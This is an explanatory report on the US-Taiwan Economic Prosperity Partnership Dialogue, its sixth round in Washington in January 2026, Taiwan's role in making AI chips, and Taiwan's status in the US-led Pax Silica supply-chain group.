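# The sixth US-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue: AI, semiconductors and drones

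## What is the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue?

The Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD) is a series of high-level economic talks between the United States and Taiwan. It began in November 2020, and its sixth round took place in Washington on 27 January 2026. The State Department leads the US side, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs usually leads Taiwan's. The agenda has covered semiconductors, telecommunications, energy, investment and public health, and by 2026 it included artificial intelligence (AI) and drones. The talks do not set tariffs or produce treaties. Two nominally private offices convene them because the governments have no diplomatic relations.

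Taiwan was nonetheless the United States' fifth-largest partner in goods trade in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The United States imported $201.4 billion of goods from Taiwan and exported $54.7 billion to it, leaving a deficit of $146.7 billion.

### Relations without embassies

Taiwan's official name is the Republic of China. Its government once ruled mainland China, but lost a civil war to the Communists and moved to the island in 1949. That year the Communists founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing. Each government claimed to represent all of China, so other states had to choose between them. In 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised Beijing's representatives as China's only legitimate ones and, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, then president in Taipei.

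In 1979, the United States broke diplomatic relations with Taiwan in order to establish them with China. The Carter administration also agreed to end a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan that had been in force since 1955. The United States said in a statement, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), that commercial and cultural ties would continue "without official government representation and without diplomatic relations". According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Taiwan have maintained close unofficial relations since then.

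The announcement surprised most members of Congress, who worried about Taiwan's safety and wanted a legal basis for the remaining relationship. Congress responded with the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), which became law on 10 April. It allows trade, cultural exchange and other dealings to continue between Americans and "the people on Taiwan", a phrase that avoids mentioning a Taiwanese state. Congress also insisted on security provisions, under which the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive arms, though the Act does not oblige it to fight for the island.

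The Taiwan Relations Act's provisions on procedure matter more for economic talks. The U.S. Code section *The American Institute in Taiwan* requires US agencies to deal with Taiwan by or through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a nonprofit corporation registered in the District of Columbia. AIT's counterpart is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington. According to AIT's list of its agreements with TECRO, the Act and Executive Order 13014 recognise TECRO's authority to act for Taiwan.

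In practice, government officials hold the talks in the two offices' names. Each office appoints a government department as its "designated representative", and AIT and TECRO sign any resulting documents. At the sixth round, for example, AIT and TECRO signed the January joint statement on supply chains and economic security while a US under secretary of state and Taiwan's economics minister looked on.

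### The memorandum of 2020

The EPPD is based on a short memorandum of understanding, the American Institute in Taiwan's *MOU between AIT and TECRO on establishing a U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership* (2020). Hsiao Bi-khim, then Taiwan's representative in Washington, signed it for TECRO at the first round, Taiwan News reported, and AIT's managing director signed for AIT. AIT designated the State Department to act for it, and TECRO designated the Ministry of Economic Affairs but kept the right to name a different designee in writing.

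The memorandum lists possible subjects for the dialogue, including secure 5G networks, supply chains, semiconductor investment and joint research, pandemic preparedness, infrastructure finance, energy, women's economic empowerment and air cargo rights. It does not list AI or drones, but the two sides may add, drop or reorder subjects before each round, so officials could put both on the agenda later without negotiating a new mandate. They may also set up working groups and invite other agencies.

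Under its third section, the memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations, and every activity under it depends on existing law and on money that legislatures have already granted. Officials at an EPPD meeting therefore cannot change a tariff, amend a tax treaty or approve a drone for sale. They can compare positions, tell working groups to carry on, issue joint statements and announce plans to negotiate elsewhere. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, described the classic round as "agenda-heavy but deliverable-light".

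That is a fair description, but some announcements have led to further action. At the first round, AIT and TECRO said they intended to negotiate an agreement on science and technology. A year later, the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint AIT and TECRO Media Note* (2021) reported that they were planning the first in-person meeting under that agreement. The dialogue started the project and set a date by which someone would ask about its progress, but the agreement itself was a separate instrument.

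The memorandum's original five-year term ended in November 2025. AIT and TECRO could extend it for another five years by written decision, and either could leave with six months' notice. They extended it in 2025, according to *U.S.–Taiwan Economic Talks Advance Supply-Chain Security and Drone Certification* (Chen, 2026), an article from the Taiwanese trade news service CENS. The article is imperfect evidence because it is brief and gives the day of the sixth round as Thursday instead of Tuesday. But the two sides met under the same name two months after the original term ended, which is consistent with a renewal.

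### Five rounds under two presidents

The first round took place in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, after he had lost the election. The talks lasted nine hours and ended at 3 a.m. Taipei time. John Deng, the minister who led for Taiwan, told reporters afterwards that the two sides had made semiconductors their top priority, Taiwan News reported. The American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2020), a fact sheet from the same weekend, set out a plan for annual meetings alternating between Washington and Taipei.

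The dialogue was a non-binding arrangement made under an outgoing administration and could easily have lapsed. For most of 2021 nobody had said whether it would continue. In October Hsiao met Jose W. Fernandez, Joe Biden's under secretary of state for economic growth, and they agreed that the dialogue was "necessary for Taiwan-U.S. economic interaction", according to a Taiwanese statement carried by CNA, Taiwan's national news agency. They set no date, but the second round took place within six weeks, by video and over Beijing's objections, the South China Morning Post reported. Fernandez led the American side in all four Biden-era rounds.

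| Round | Date and format | Led by | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 November 2020, Washington and online | Keith Krach (US); John Deng, minister without portfolio (Taiwan) | Semiconductors and other supply chains, 5G security, health, science, infrastructure, investment screening, women's economic empowerment |
| 2 | 22 November 2021, online | Jose W. Fernandez (US); Wang Mei-hua, economics minister, and Wu Tsung-tsong, science minister (Taiwan) | Supply chains, economic coercion, the digital economy and 5G, science and technology |
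| 3 | 14 December 2022, online | Fernandez (US) | Broad economic agenda, informed by a State Department visit to Taiwan in the same week |
| 4 | 8 December 2023, Washington and Taipei, linked by video | Fernandez (US); Wang (Taiwan) | Energy transition, sustainable development, supply chains, investment |
| 5 | 23 October 2024, online | Fernandez (US); Kuo Jyh-huei, economics minister (Taiwan) | Economic cooperation, with the US government's development lender taking part |

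The agenda changed with events. In 2020, at the height of the pandemic, the two sides discussed protective equipment and vaccines. In 2021, "economic coercion", the use of trade pressure for political ends, became a main theme. The participants listed it in the U.S. State Department's *2021 U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD)* (2021) and also discussed Taiwan's new office in Lithuania, which had angered Beijing. Energy became prominent in the fourth round, according to Taiwan News. Fernandez brought the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, to the fifth round, according to the U.S. State Department's *The 2024 Fifth U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2024).

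The pandemic ended the plan to alternate between capitals, and three of the five rounds took place entirely by video. For the third round, the State Department sent a delegation to Taiwan for five days, as it noted in *The 2022 Third U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2022). For the fourth, a deputy minister travelled to Washington while the minister stayed in Taiwan (Taiwan Today, 2023).

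The meetings also did not stay annual. The sixth round came fifteen months after the fifth, and none was held in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. The dialogue had begun during his first term. Hou (2026), in *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue*, noted that the sixth round was the first since he returned to office. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, said in the Presidential Office's *President Lai holds press conference on Taiwan-US Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2026) that the two chief representatives had not met in person for an EPPD round since the series started in 2020.

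### How it differs from a trade negotiation

The EPPD is one of several channels between the two sides, and they are easy to mix up. Deng listed four in a 2022 talk, *Strengthening the U.S.-Taiwan Economic Partnership*. Each has its own home in Washington, which the US-Taiwan Business Council's *Current Status of U.S. Taiwan Bilateral Relations* (2023) helps to sort out:

- The EPPD belongs to the State Department.
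- The Technology, Trade and Investment Collaboration platform belongs to the Commerce Department.
- The Trade and Investment Framework Agreement, an older forum for trade complaints and consultations, belongs to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).
- The Initiative on 21st-Century Trade also belongs to USTR. It is a negotiation, and its purpose is to produce agreements.

The Initiative's procedure looks the same as the dialogue's from outside. USTR's *Readout of January Negotiating Round* (2023) shows that USTR officials also acted as AIT's designated representative when they spent four days in Taipei negotiating the Initiative in January 2023. Unlike the dialogue, the Initiative's negotiations produce rules that both sides then have to apply, on matters such as customs procedures, regulation, anti-corruption, digital trade, labour and state-owned enterprises.

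Congress has passed a law on the Initiative but no comparable law on the EPPD, which has no text to implement. The law, which Biden signed on 7 August 2023, implements the first agreement reached under the Initiative. It also requires congressional oversight of later negotiations, because members felt that the executive had gone too far without them. A second phase, on agriculture, labour and the environment, opened a week after the signing with no deadline, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *Current Status of U.S.-Taiwan Bilateral Relations*.

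The tariff talks of 2025 and 2026 are another track. They followed Trump's announcement of new tariffs in April 2025 and led to the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), signed on 12 February 2026. At the press conference on the sixth round, Lai distinguished these talks from the dialogue, saying that tariff negotiations were only one part of cooperation with the United States. Lai ended by asking Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, to handle the tariff agreement professionally and across party lines, a request that the dialogue did not call for.

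### How an AI chip is made, and why in Taiwan

Deng's 2020 remark about semiconductors still explains much of what Washington wants from these talks. The chips that train and run AI models are advanced logic chips, which do calculations, rather than memory chips, which store data. Several companies, usually in different countries, share the work of making an advanced logic chip.

Making an AI chip starts with a design firm. The best known, Nvidia, is "fabless", meaning it owns no fabrication plant, or fab. Its engineers design a circuit of many billions of transistors and turn it into a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip. They send these to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms have designed. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

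The foundry transfers the patterns to plates called masks. It coats a silicon disc, the wafer, with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed and deposits new material. It repeats this for each layer, which takes weeks in total. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. One wafer holds many copies of the chip, some of them faulty. The share that works, called the yield, largely determines the cost of each usable chip.

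Testing and packaging come next. Machines check the chips, cut the wafer apart and mount the working chips on a base that connects them to the rest of the computer. This last step has become difficult for AI chips because the processor has to exchange data with memory extremely fast. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a densely wired layer. The International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* lists CoWoS among the packaging technologies in which TSMC and others are investing. Most of the finished chips go back to American customers.

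About 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips are physically made in Taiwan, according to *All-In on AI* (May 2026) by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) and DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), both from the same spring, put TSMC's share alone at over 90 per cent. That figure is for the company, which also has a working fab in Arizona.

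Taiwan's share depends heavily on which chips count as advanced. In 2023 the research firm TrendForce used a wider definition that included the 7-nanometre generation as well as the newer 5- and 3-nanometre ones. By that definition Taiwan had 80 per cent, which TrendForce expected to fall to 66 per cent by 2026 (Taipei Times, 2023). Taiwan's main companies had 47 per cent of all foundry work, including older generations. The figure of "about 90 per cent" is therefore sound only for the most advanced chips, including AI chips.

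Haver Analytics' *From Foundries to Fortunes* (2026) attributes Taiwan's hold on leading-edge chipmaking to early specialisation, fast growth and an unmatched record of protecting customers' designs. That record matters a good deal to fabless firms, which hand their most valuable property to the foundry. The Stimson Center puts more weight on geography. More than 300 Taiwanese companies cover design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing within a short distance of one another, and they draw on workers whose skills take years to acquire. A rival can buy ASML's machines, but it would still have to build up the suppliers and staff and learn to get high yields from the machines.

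Taiwan's fabs depend on imports. Besides the Dutch machines, they need gallium and germanium, which come almost exclusively from Chinese companies, and helium, about a third of which comes from Qatar. American efforts to bring production home have begun to shift some output, but slowly. By May 2026, one of the six fabs that TSMC then planned in Arizona was operating. The Stimson Center expected the United States to keep relying on Taiwan for most of its supply.

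## What happened at the sixth round in January 2026?

The sixth round of the EPPD took place in Washington on 27 January 2026. The two sides had settled terms on tariffs and Taiwanese investment twelve days earlier, so the dialogue could focus on other subjects. Officials discussed AI supply chains, digital infrastructure, critical minerals, drones and tax barriers to investment. They produced one signed document, the January joint statement. It endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, a US-led group of governments that coordinates supply chains for AI. Officials left much of the practical work to working groups that had not yet been set up.

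### The meeting

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economics minister, led the talks. According to *MODA Promotes Strategic Alignment for AI Development Amid Deepening Digital Cooperation*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Kung's delegation included three deputy ministers: Isabel Hou for digital affairs, Chen Ming-chi for foreign affairs and Liu Kuo-wei for education. Chang Pei-zen, president of the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), also attended, as did officials from the National Science and Technology Council and other ministries.

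The participants' roles matched the agenda fairly closely. The two sides were to discuss training AI specialists, a matter for the education ministry. ITRI, a government-sponsored research institute, had just signed an agreement on drones with an American industry association. Isabel Hou also met US agencies during the trip to talk about AI governance, communications and the digital industry.

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, is not on the digital ministry's list of attendees, but he clearly had a part in the round. President Lai thanked Lin and Kung together at his press conference on 3 February and said both had briefed him that morning.

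A severe winter storm disrupted the visit. Lai said in remarks published by Taiwan's Presidential Office that Washington was under a state of emergency and federal offices had temporarily closed. Reports differ on where the officials met, possibly because of the storm. The State Department and several Taiwanese ministries said they met in Washington, but Focus Taiwan, the English-language site of the news agency CNA, reported that the signing took place in Virginia.

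Both could be right, since the officials may have met at AIT's head office while federal buildings were shut. The Taipei Times calls that office AIT's "Washington Headquarters", but it is in Arlington, Virginia, just across the river from the capital. The Taiwanese readouts do not name a building, so the meeting place is a guess.

### The chairs' first meeting in person

Taiwanese officials emphasized that the two chairs met face to face, but their wording is ambiguous. Lai called it the first in-person meeting of the principal representatives "since the first EPPD was held in 2020". Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs used a similar phrase in *The 2026 Sixth Taiwan-U.S. Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD) Concludes* (2026). Either phrase could mean that the chairs had met in person in 2020 and then not again for five years.

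Records of the earlier rounds suggest that the chairs had never met in person at an EPPD round before. Keith Krach led the first round from Washington, but his counterpart, John Deng, was to join by video from Taipei with the economics and science ministers, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's advance notice, *The United States and Taiwan to Convene Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue*. Deputy economics minister C.C. Chen led the small group that flew to Washington, where Taiwan's representative, Hsiao Bi-khim, joined them.

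The chairs also met remotely in the next four rounds. Three took place online, and in 2023 Jose W. Fernandez led from Washington while Wang Mei-hua led from Taipei, Taiwan Today reported. The 2026 round was therefore the first with both chairs in the same room, though other Taiwanese officials had attended in person before, including at the first round.

### The January joint statement

The document's full English title is *Joint Statement on the Pax Silica Declaration and U.S.-Taiwan Economic Security Cooperation*, as the Stimson Center cites it from the State Department's site. Taiwanese ministries give the last part as "U.S.-Taiwan Cooperation on Economic Security". There was one joint statement covering both subjects, although a Reuters article published by The Star as *US calls Taiwan 'vital partner' after high-level tech and AI talks* reported that the two sides had signed "statements"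 on them.

In its clearest provision, the two sides endorsed the principles of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the United States and a group of partners had agreed in December 2025. Those principles are general, and endorsing them does not require a government to do anything specific. The declaration's signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. They recognise that a reliable supply chain is "indispensable to our mutual economic security", that AI will matter greatly to long-term prosperity, and that trustworthy systems are essential to security.

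In the joint statement, the United States and Taiwan also agreed to promote prosperity, economic security and technological progress through their economic partnership, according to the Stimson Center's summary. These are the same three aims as in the declaration's opening sentence, here applied to the two sides. Lai went further at his press conference, saying that they had affirmed a "roadmap" for cooperation, in Focus Taiwan's paraphrase, but he gave no stages or dates for it.

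The joint statement that AIT and TECRO signed appears to be less detailed than some summaries suggest. BowerGroupAsia, a consultancy, described it as framed around chip supply chains, certification of drone components, economic coercion, projects in third countries and tax barriers to investment. But according to CNA's Hou, the State Department presented most of these as subjects the officials had discussed, and it reported the signing separately. They are therefore safer to treat as the meeting's agenda than as signed terms.

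The same caution applies to the many plans to "explore" satellites, AI training or foreign projects, which come from the Taiwanese economics ministry's account of the talks. The ministry published that account on its own behalf, so it shows what Taiwan understood the two sides had agreed but does not commit Washington to the wording.

Neither government has reported any firm commitments in the joint statement. Their accounts mention no spending, legal changes, product approvals or deadlines. CNA called the statement a "pact", which suggests something stronger than what either side has described.

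It is also very unlikely to be legally binding on either side. Singapore, which signed the Pax Silica Declaration, described it as "non-binding" in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Taiwan and the United States are unlikely to take on legal duties by endorsing the principles of a declaration that creates none for its signatories. The dialogue's founding memorandum also rules out legally binding obligations.

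AIT and TECRO also act for their governments in agreements that have legal force, so whether the January joint statement is binding depends more on its content than on who signed it. Lai drew roughly this distinction in his speech. He said that the first agreement under the Initiative on 21st-Century Trade had "entered into force" and laid a legal foundation for trade, but he described the joint statement only as a demonstration of "shared commitment".

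The United States had issued a similar joint statement with Japan a month earlier. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, noted "with satisfaction" that the two countries' economic cooperation had become an indispensable part of their alliance. It also cited memorandums that their leaders and ministers had already signed on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology. Japan then signed the Pax Silica Declaration as well. Because Taiwan did not sign the declaration, its bilateral statement with the United States is the main formal expression of its support for the group.

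Helberg had hinted at this route in December. When a Taiwanese reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, Helberg asked for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". On the day of the signing, he called the joint statement a "major milestone", according to Hou, but he gave no date for Taiwan's entry.

### Seven areas, four pillars

The State Department published a short note on the day of the talks. It listed supply chain security across the "AI tech stack" (the layers AI depends on, from minerals and chips to data centres and models), certification of drone components, trusted digital infrastructure and critical minerals. The department said the discussions focused on progress against economic coercion, cooperation in third countries and tax-related barriers to investment.

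The note does not use the word "semiconductor", and Taiwan's economics ministry does not list chips separately among its seven areas, although chips were once the dialogue's top priority. The most likely explanation is that the investment memorandum signed on 15 January had just dealt with chip tariffs and investment. The phrase "AI tech stack" also covers chips without naming them.

The ministry gave a longer account than the State Department. Tseng, Mazzetta and Huang (2026) reported its main points the next day in *Taiwan, U.S. to agree several areas of economic security cooperation*, and BowerGroupAsia summarised it area by area. The table lists each of the ministry's seven areas beside the closest subject in the State Department's note.

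| Area in Taiwan's list | What Taiwan reported | Closest subject in the American note |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chains | Promote company partnerships in AI and robotics; continue work on Traditional Chinese language data | Supply chain security across the AI tech stack |
| Digital infrastructure | Explore satellite cooperation; protect undersea cables; work on open networks and 6G | Trusted digital infrastructure |
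| Critical minerals | Cooperate on mining, refining, new sources and recycling of electronic waste | Critical minerals |
| Drones | Develop routes to certification and a "non-red" supply chain, one without Chinese parts or suppliers | Certification of drone components |
| High-tech talent | Train AI specialists; exchange views on an "AI academy" | None |
| Third countries | Explore joint projects, including in the Philippines and Latin America | Cooperation in third countries |
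| Bilateral economic cooperation | Coordinate investment screening; speed up work on double taxation | Tax-related barriers to investment |

The two lists overlap on most points. The clearest difference is that the State Department mentioned economic coercion, which has no heading of its own in Taiwan's list, while Taiwan included talent. Taiwan also described the drone work more broadly. The American note refers to certifying components, and the Taiwanese ministry added the aim of building a supply chain that reduces dependence on China.

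Even summaries of the Taiwanese account differ slightly. Tseng and her colleagues reported that the two sides wanted to speed up reviews of investment applications. BowerGroupAsia described closer coordination on investment screening, in which governments check foreign investments for security risks. Faster reviews would help companies waiting for approval, but closer coordination could equally mean more checks. The CNA report alone is therefore not a sound basis for expecting faster approvals.

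Lai gave a shorter version of the same agenda in his "four pillars" of supply chain security, critical minerals, cooperation in third countries and bilateral cooperation. Three of these match items in the ministry's list, and the first is broad enough to cover AI, digital infrastructure and drones. Later in the speech, Lai mentioned those three subjects separately when he called the round the "most diverse and comprehensive EPPD to date". He also made promises on behalf of Taiwan alone, to align more quickly with international trade standards and to keep its laws predictable and transparent.

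The larger disagreement is about how much the two sides settled. The State Department described topics and discussions. Taiwan's economics ministry announced "Seven Key Agreements" in its headline, but wrote below it only that "discussions focused on seven key areas" and that both sides had explored ways to deepen the relationship. Premier Cho Jung-tai made the strongest claim, telling his cabinet that the two sides had reached "specific conclusions and key decisions" in all seven areas, according to the Executive Yuan's *Taiwan-U.S. economic dialogue yields consensus on seven key areas*.

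The details do not support Cho's version very well. The two sides reportedly plan to explore cooperation on satellites and third countries, and officials exchanged views on the AI academy. The digital ministry wrote that the two sides "have reached a consensus and are in discussion" on language data for AI, which suggests that they agreed on the subject but had not yet decided what to do about it. The plans for drone certification and double taxation are more definite, since they are at least aimed at a specific problem, but that work is also still to come.

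Taiwan's government had a domestic reason to present the results as strong. It was about to ask the Legislative Yuan, where the opposition parties together hold a majority, to consider the tariff agreement, while the State Department faced no such vote. Describing the dialogue as a series of decisions would have helped Taiwan's government show that its wider approach to Washington was working.

### The "vital partner" sentence

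The phrase "vital partner" in the headlines comes from a note that the State Department issued on its own behalf. The department wrote that "Taiwan is a vital partner on these and other important economic initiatives", and then described the role of Taiwan's advanced manufacturing in the growth of AI. Reuters quoted the "vital partner" sentence immediately after reporting the signing of the joint statement.

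In that order of events, "these" refers to Pax Silica and the two sides' cooperation on economic security. The department was therefore praising Taiwan as an economic partner, chiefly as a manufacturer. The sentence makes no broader political or military promise and does not address Taiwan's diplomatic status, though a headline shortened to "US calls Taiwan 'vital partner'" could suggest such a promise.

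In June 2026, when Taiwan attended the second Pax Silica summit in Washington, the department again stressed the role of Taiwan's advanced manufacturing in the AI revolution. It made the statement in a written reply to CNA, which the agency reported in Japanese in Focus Taiwan's *台湾がパックス・シリカ会合に出席 「AI革命の重要な担い手」＝米国務省* (2026). The repetition suggests settled policy language more than a compliment for the occasion.

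In a more political statement, Taiwan's economics ministry said the two sides agreed that the world's prosperity and economic security depend heavily on a peaceful and stable Taiwan Strait. Reuters attributed this to the ministry, not to the State Department. The Americans may well have agreed with it in the meeting, but Taiwan chose to publicise it.

### Working groups and a seventh round

The economics ministry said both sides planned to continue through working groups on "important cooperation topics". A week later, Lai was a little more cautious, saying that Taiwan and the United States would "prepare to establish" the groups so that officials could keep in close contact on supply chains and other shared concerns. Neither gave the number of groups, their specific subjects, their chairs or a date for a first meeting.

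It is unclear whether any of the groups had begun work by December 2026. The dialogue's founding memorandum already allows them, so the two sides could set them up without a new agreement, but agencies would have to be willing to provide staff and keep meeting. Cho ordered Taiwan's ministries to coordinate and pursue the follow-up work in their own fields, which they could do without waiting for a joint group.

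BowerGroupAsia expected the first practical results to come from drones, trusted infrastructure and projects in third countries. The forecast seems reasonable for drones, because ITRI and its American partner had signed their agreement before the talks began and did not depend on a new working group. It is harder to judge for third countries, where the two sides had named places to look for projects but had not announced any.

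Contacts continued after January. Taiwan took part in the Pax Silica summit on 25 June as a non-signatory participant, which means it attends and cooperates but has not signed the declaration. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, opened the summit by calling for critical technologies to be kept in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). However, the summit involved many governments and was not a round of the EPPD.

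As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the two sides had held or scheduled a seventh round. This does not yet mean the dialogue has stalled, because an annual schedule would put the next round around the end of January 2027, and more than a year passed between the fifth and sixth rounds. If the two sides returned to their original plan of alternating between capitals, Taipei would host the seventh round, and the American chair would have to travel to Taiwan or join by video.

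## What is Pax Silica, and what is Taiwan's place in it?

The State Department launched Pax Silica, its group for coordinating AI supply chains, in Washington on 12 December 2025. It had seven signatories at launch and 25 by August 2026. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound used to make the silicon in chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that the group depends on, but it has not signed the founding declaration. It endorsed the declaration's principles in the January joint statement and was still a non-signatory participant in early December 2026.

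### What the signatories agree to

The signatories expect AI to reorganise the world economy and raise demand for energy, minerals, factories and computing hardware. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, they encourage partnerships in eight layers of the AI tech stack, from the bottom up: energy, mineral refining, transport, advanced manufacturing, computing and chips, networks, foundation models (large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots) and software applications.

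They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find suppliers that follow fair market practices. One concern is dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. If a state pays its refineries to produce more than the market needs, prices fall, private competitors close and buyers have fewer suppliers. The signatories intend to coordinate against such practices, strengthen investment security and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole stack.

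In February 2026, the Emirati AI company G42 proposed a system for such enforcement that would continuously track where advanced American chips are and who controls them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Companies would accept close monitoring, which would give the United States more reason to let them buy the chips.

The declaration does not have the force of a treaty. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but do not promise any particular action by a particular date. The text provides for no secretariat, budget or penalties, and no procedure for admitting members or settling disputes.

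Jacob Helberg, who designed the initiative, told Reuters that the declaration was "meant to be an operational document", according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. But the declaration alone gives officials little to act on, and most of the practical work depends on separate agreements between the United States and each partner. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, calls this a "hub-and-spoke model".

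Two versions of the text are circulating. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a blunter one, in which governments oppose "coercive dependencies" and commit to building only networks free from control by "countries or entities of concern". Those phrases do not appear in the Japanese ministry's copy or in the copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website. Governments probably signed this milder version, since the Japanese copy has signature lines. Neither version names China, but a government whose networks still contain Chinese equipment could sign the milder one more easily.

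### Who has signed

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The largest expansion came at the second summit, in June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that Helberg announced nine new signatories there and put the total at 22.

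| Period | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| By April 2026 | India, Philippines, Sweden | 12 |
| May 2026 | Norway | 13 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 22 |
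| By August 2026 | Three more | 25 |

The Netherlands matters more than most members because ASML is based there. Sources disagree on when the country joined. *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that it joined at the launch, while Asia Times wrote that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates had attended without signing. The Stimson Center counted the Netherlands as a signatory in a list for April 2026.

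The Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 24 June, when its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington with Helberg present (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). Helberg also named the country among that week's newcomers in the State Department's June announcement. The European Commission signed for the EU the same week (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

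Greece presents a similar problem. CNA listed it as a signatory in February, but Helberg announced it in June. If nine of the 22 signatories are new, 13 joined earlier, which is the number without Greece and the Netherlands. Counting those two also explains why Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026) gave Norway a higher number in May than the table does. Adding Norway to the Stimson Center's list of 14, which includes both countries, gives the same count.

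It is less clear who joined after Helberg's announcement. The State Department listed ten new countries for the week, not nine, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Finland is probably one of the three extra members, since Middle East AI News already described it as a member in June. Italy may be another, because Helberg had suggested it would join soon.

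On 15 November 2026, ten members (the original seven plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India) signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) reported that one of their aims is to stop sensitive know-how from leaking out of member countries.

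The ten did not specify how they would carry out these plans. The document still drew criticism in China, where Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused them of building "an exclusive small circle". The group is smaller than Pax Silica as a whole, leaving out the EU, Germany and the Netherlands.

### Taiwan's status

Taiwan was not on the list of participants and guests that the State Department released the day before the first summit. But a fact sheet on the group's website credited Taiwan with "guest contributions", alongside the EU, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries.

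Helberg rejected the idea that Washington had sidelined Taiwan. He told reporters on 16 December that Taiwan had accepted a US invitation, had been "at the table" and had joined the discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei through the EPPD.

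Later that month Helberg answered differently, saying that Taiwan might sign at a later date "if there is a mutual coming of the minds on the text" (quoted in Lin, 2026, *Lai: Taiwan-U.S. joint statement a boost to economic security*). That suggests the wording was an obstacle, though he did not say which words or who objected to them.

The January joint statement brought Taiwan closer to Pax Silica but did not settle whether it had joined. The two sides agreed to deepen their cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories", a phrase that treats Taiwan as separate from the signatories. At the time, Chen, Ma and Gorin reported in *Washington Talks Boost US-Taiwan Cooperation on AI, Supply Chains*, for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, that it was unclear whether Taiwan had officially signed up.

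By June, Taiwan's status was clearer. It sent Isabel Hou, its deputy digital minister, to the second summit, and Focus Taiwan described it as a non-signatory participant. Some observers still count Taiwan as part of the group, including Bean, who gives the membership as 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan".

Helberg's first explanation, that Washington wanted to avoid duplication, is not very convincing by itself. Japan also has extensive economic talks with the United States, yet it signed the declaration. Taiwan could cooperate through the EPPD without signing, but that does not explain why it could not also sign.

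Taiwan's diplomatic position is a more likely reason, although neither government has confirmed it. None of the 22 signatories that Helberg counted in June recognises Taiwan's government, and Beijing objects when other governments treat the island as a state. AIT and TECRO have an established way of signing documents with each other, but in a declaration with many signatories, every other government would have to accept Taiwan's signature beside its own. The declaration also refers to making "our nations stronger".

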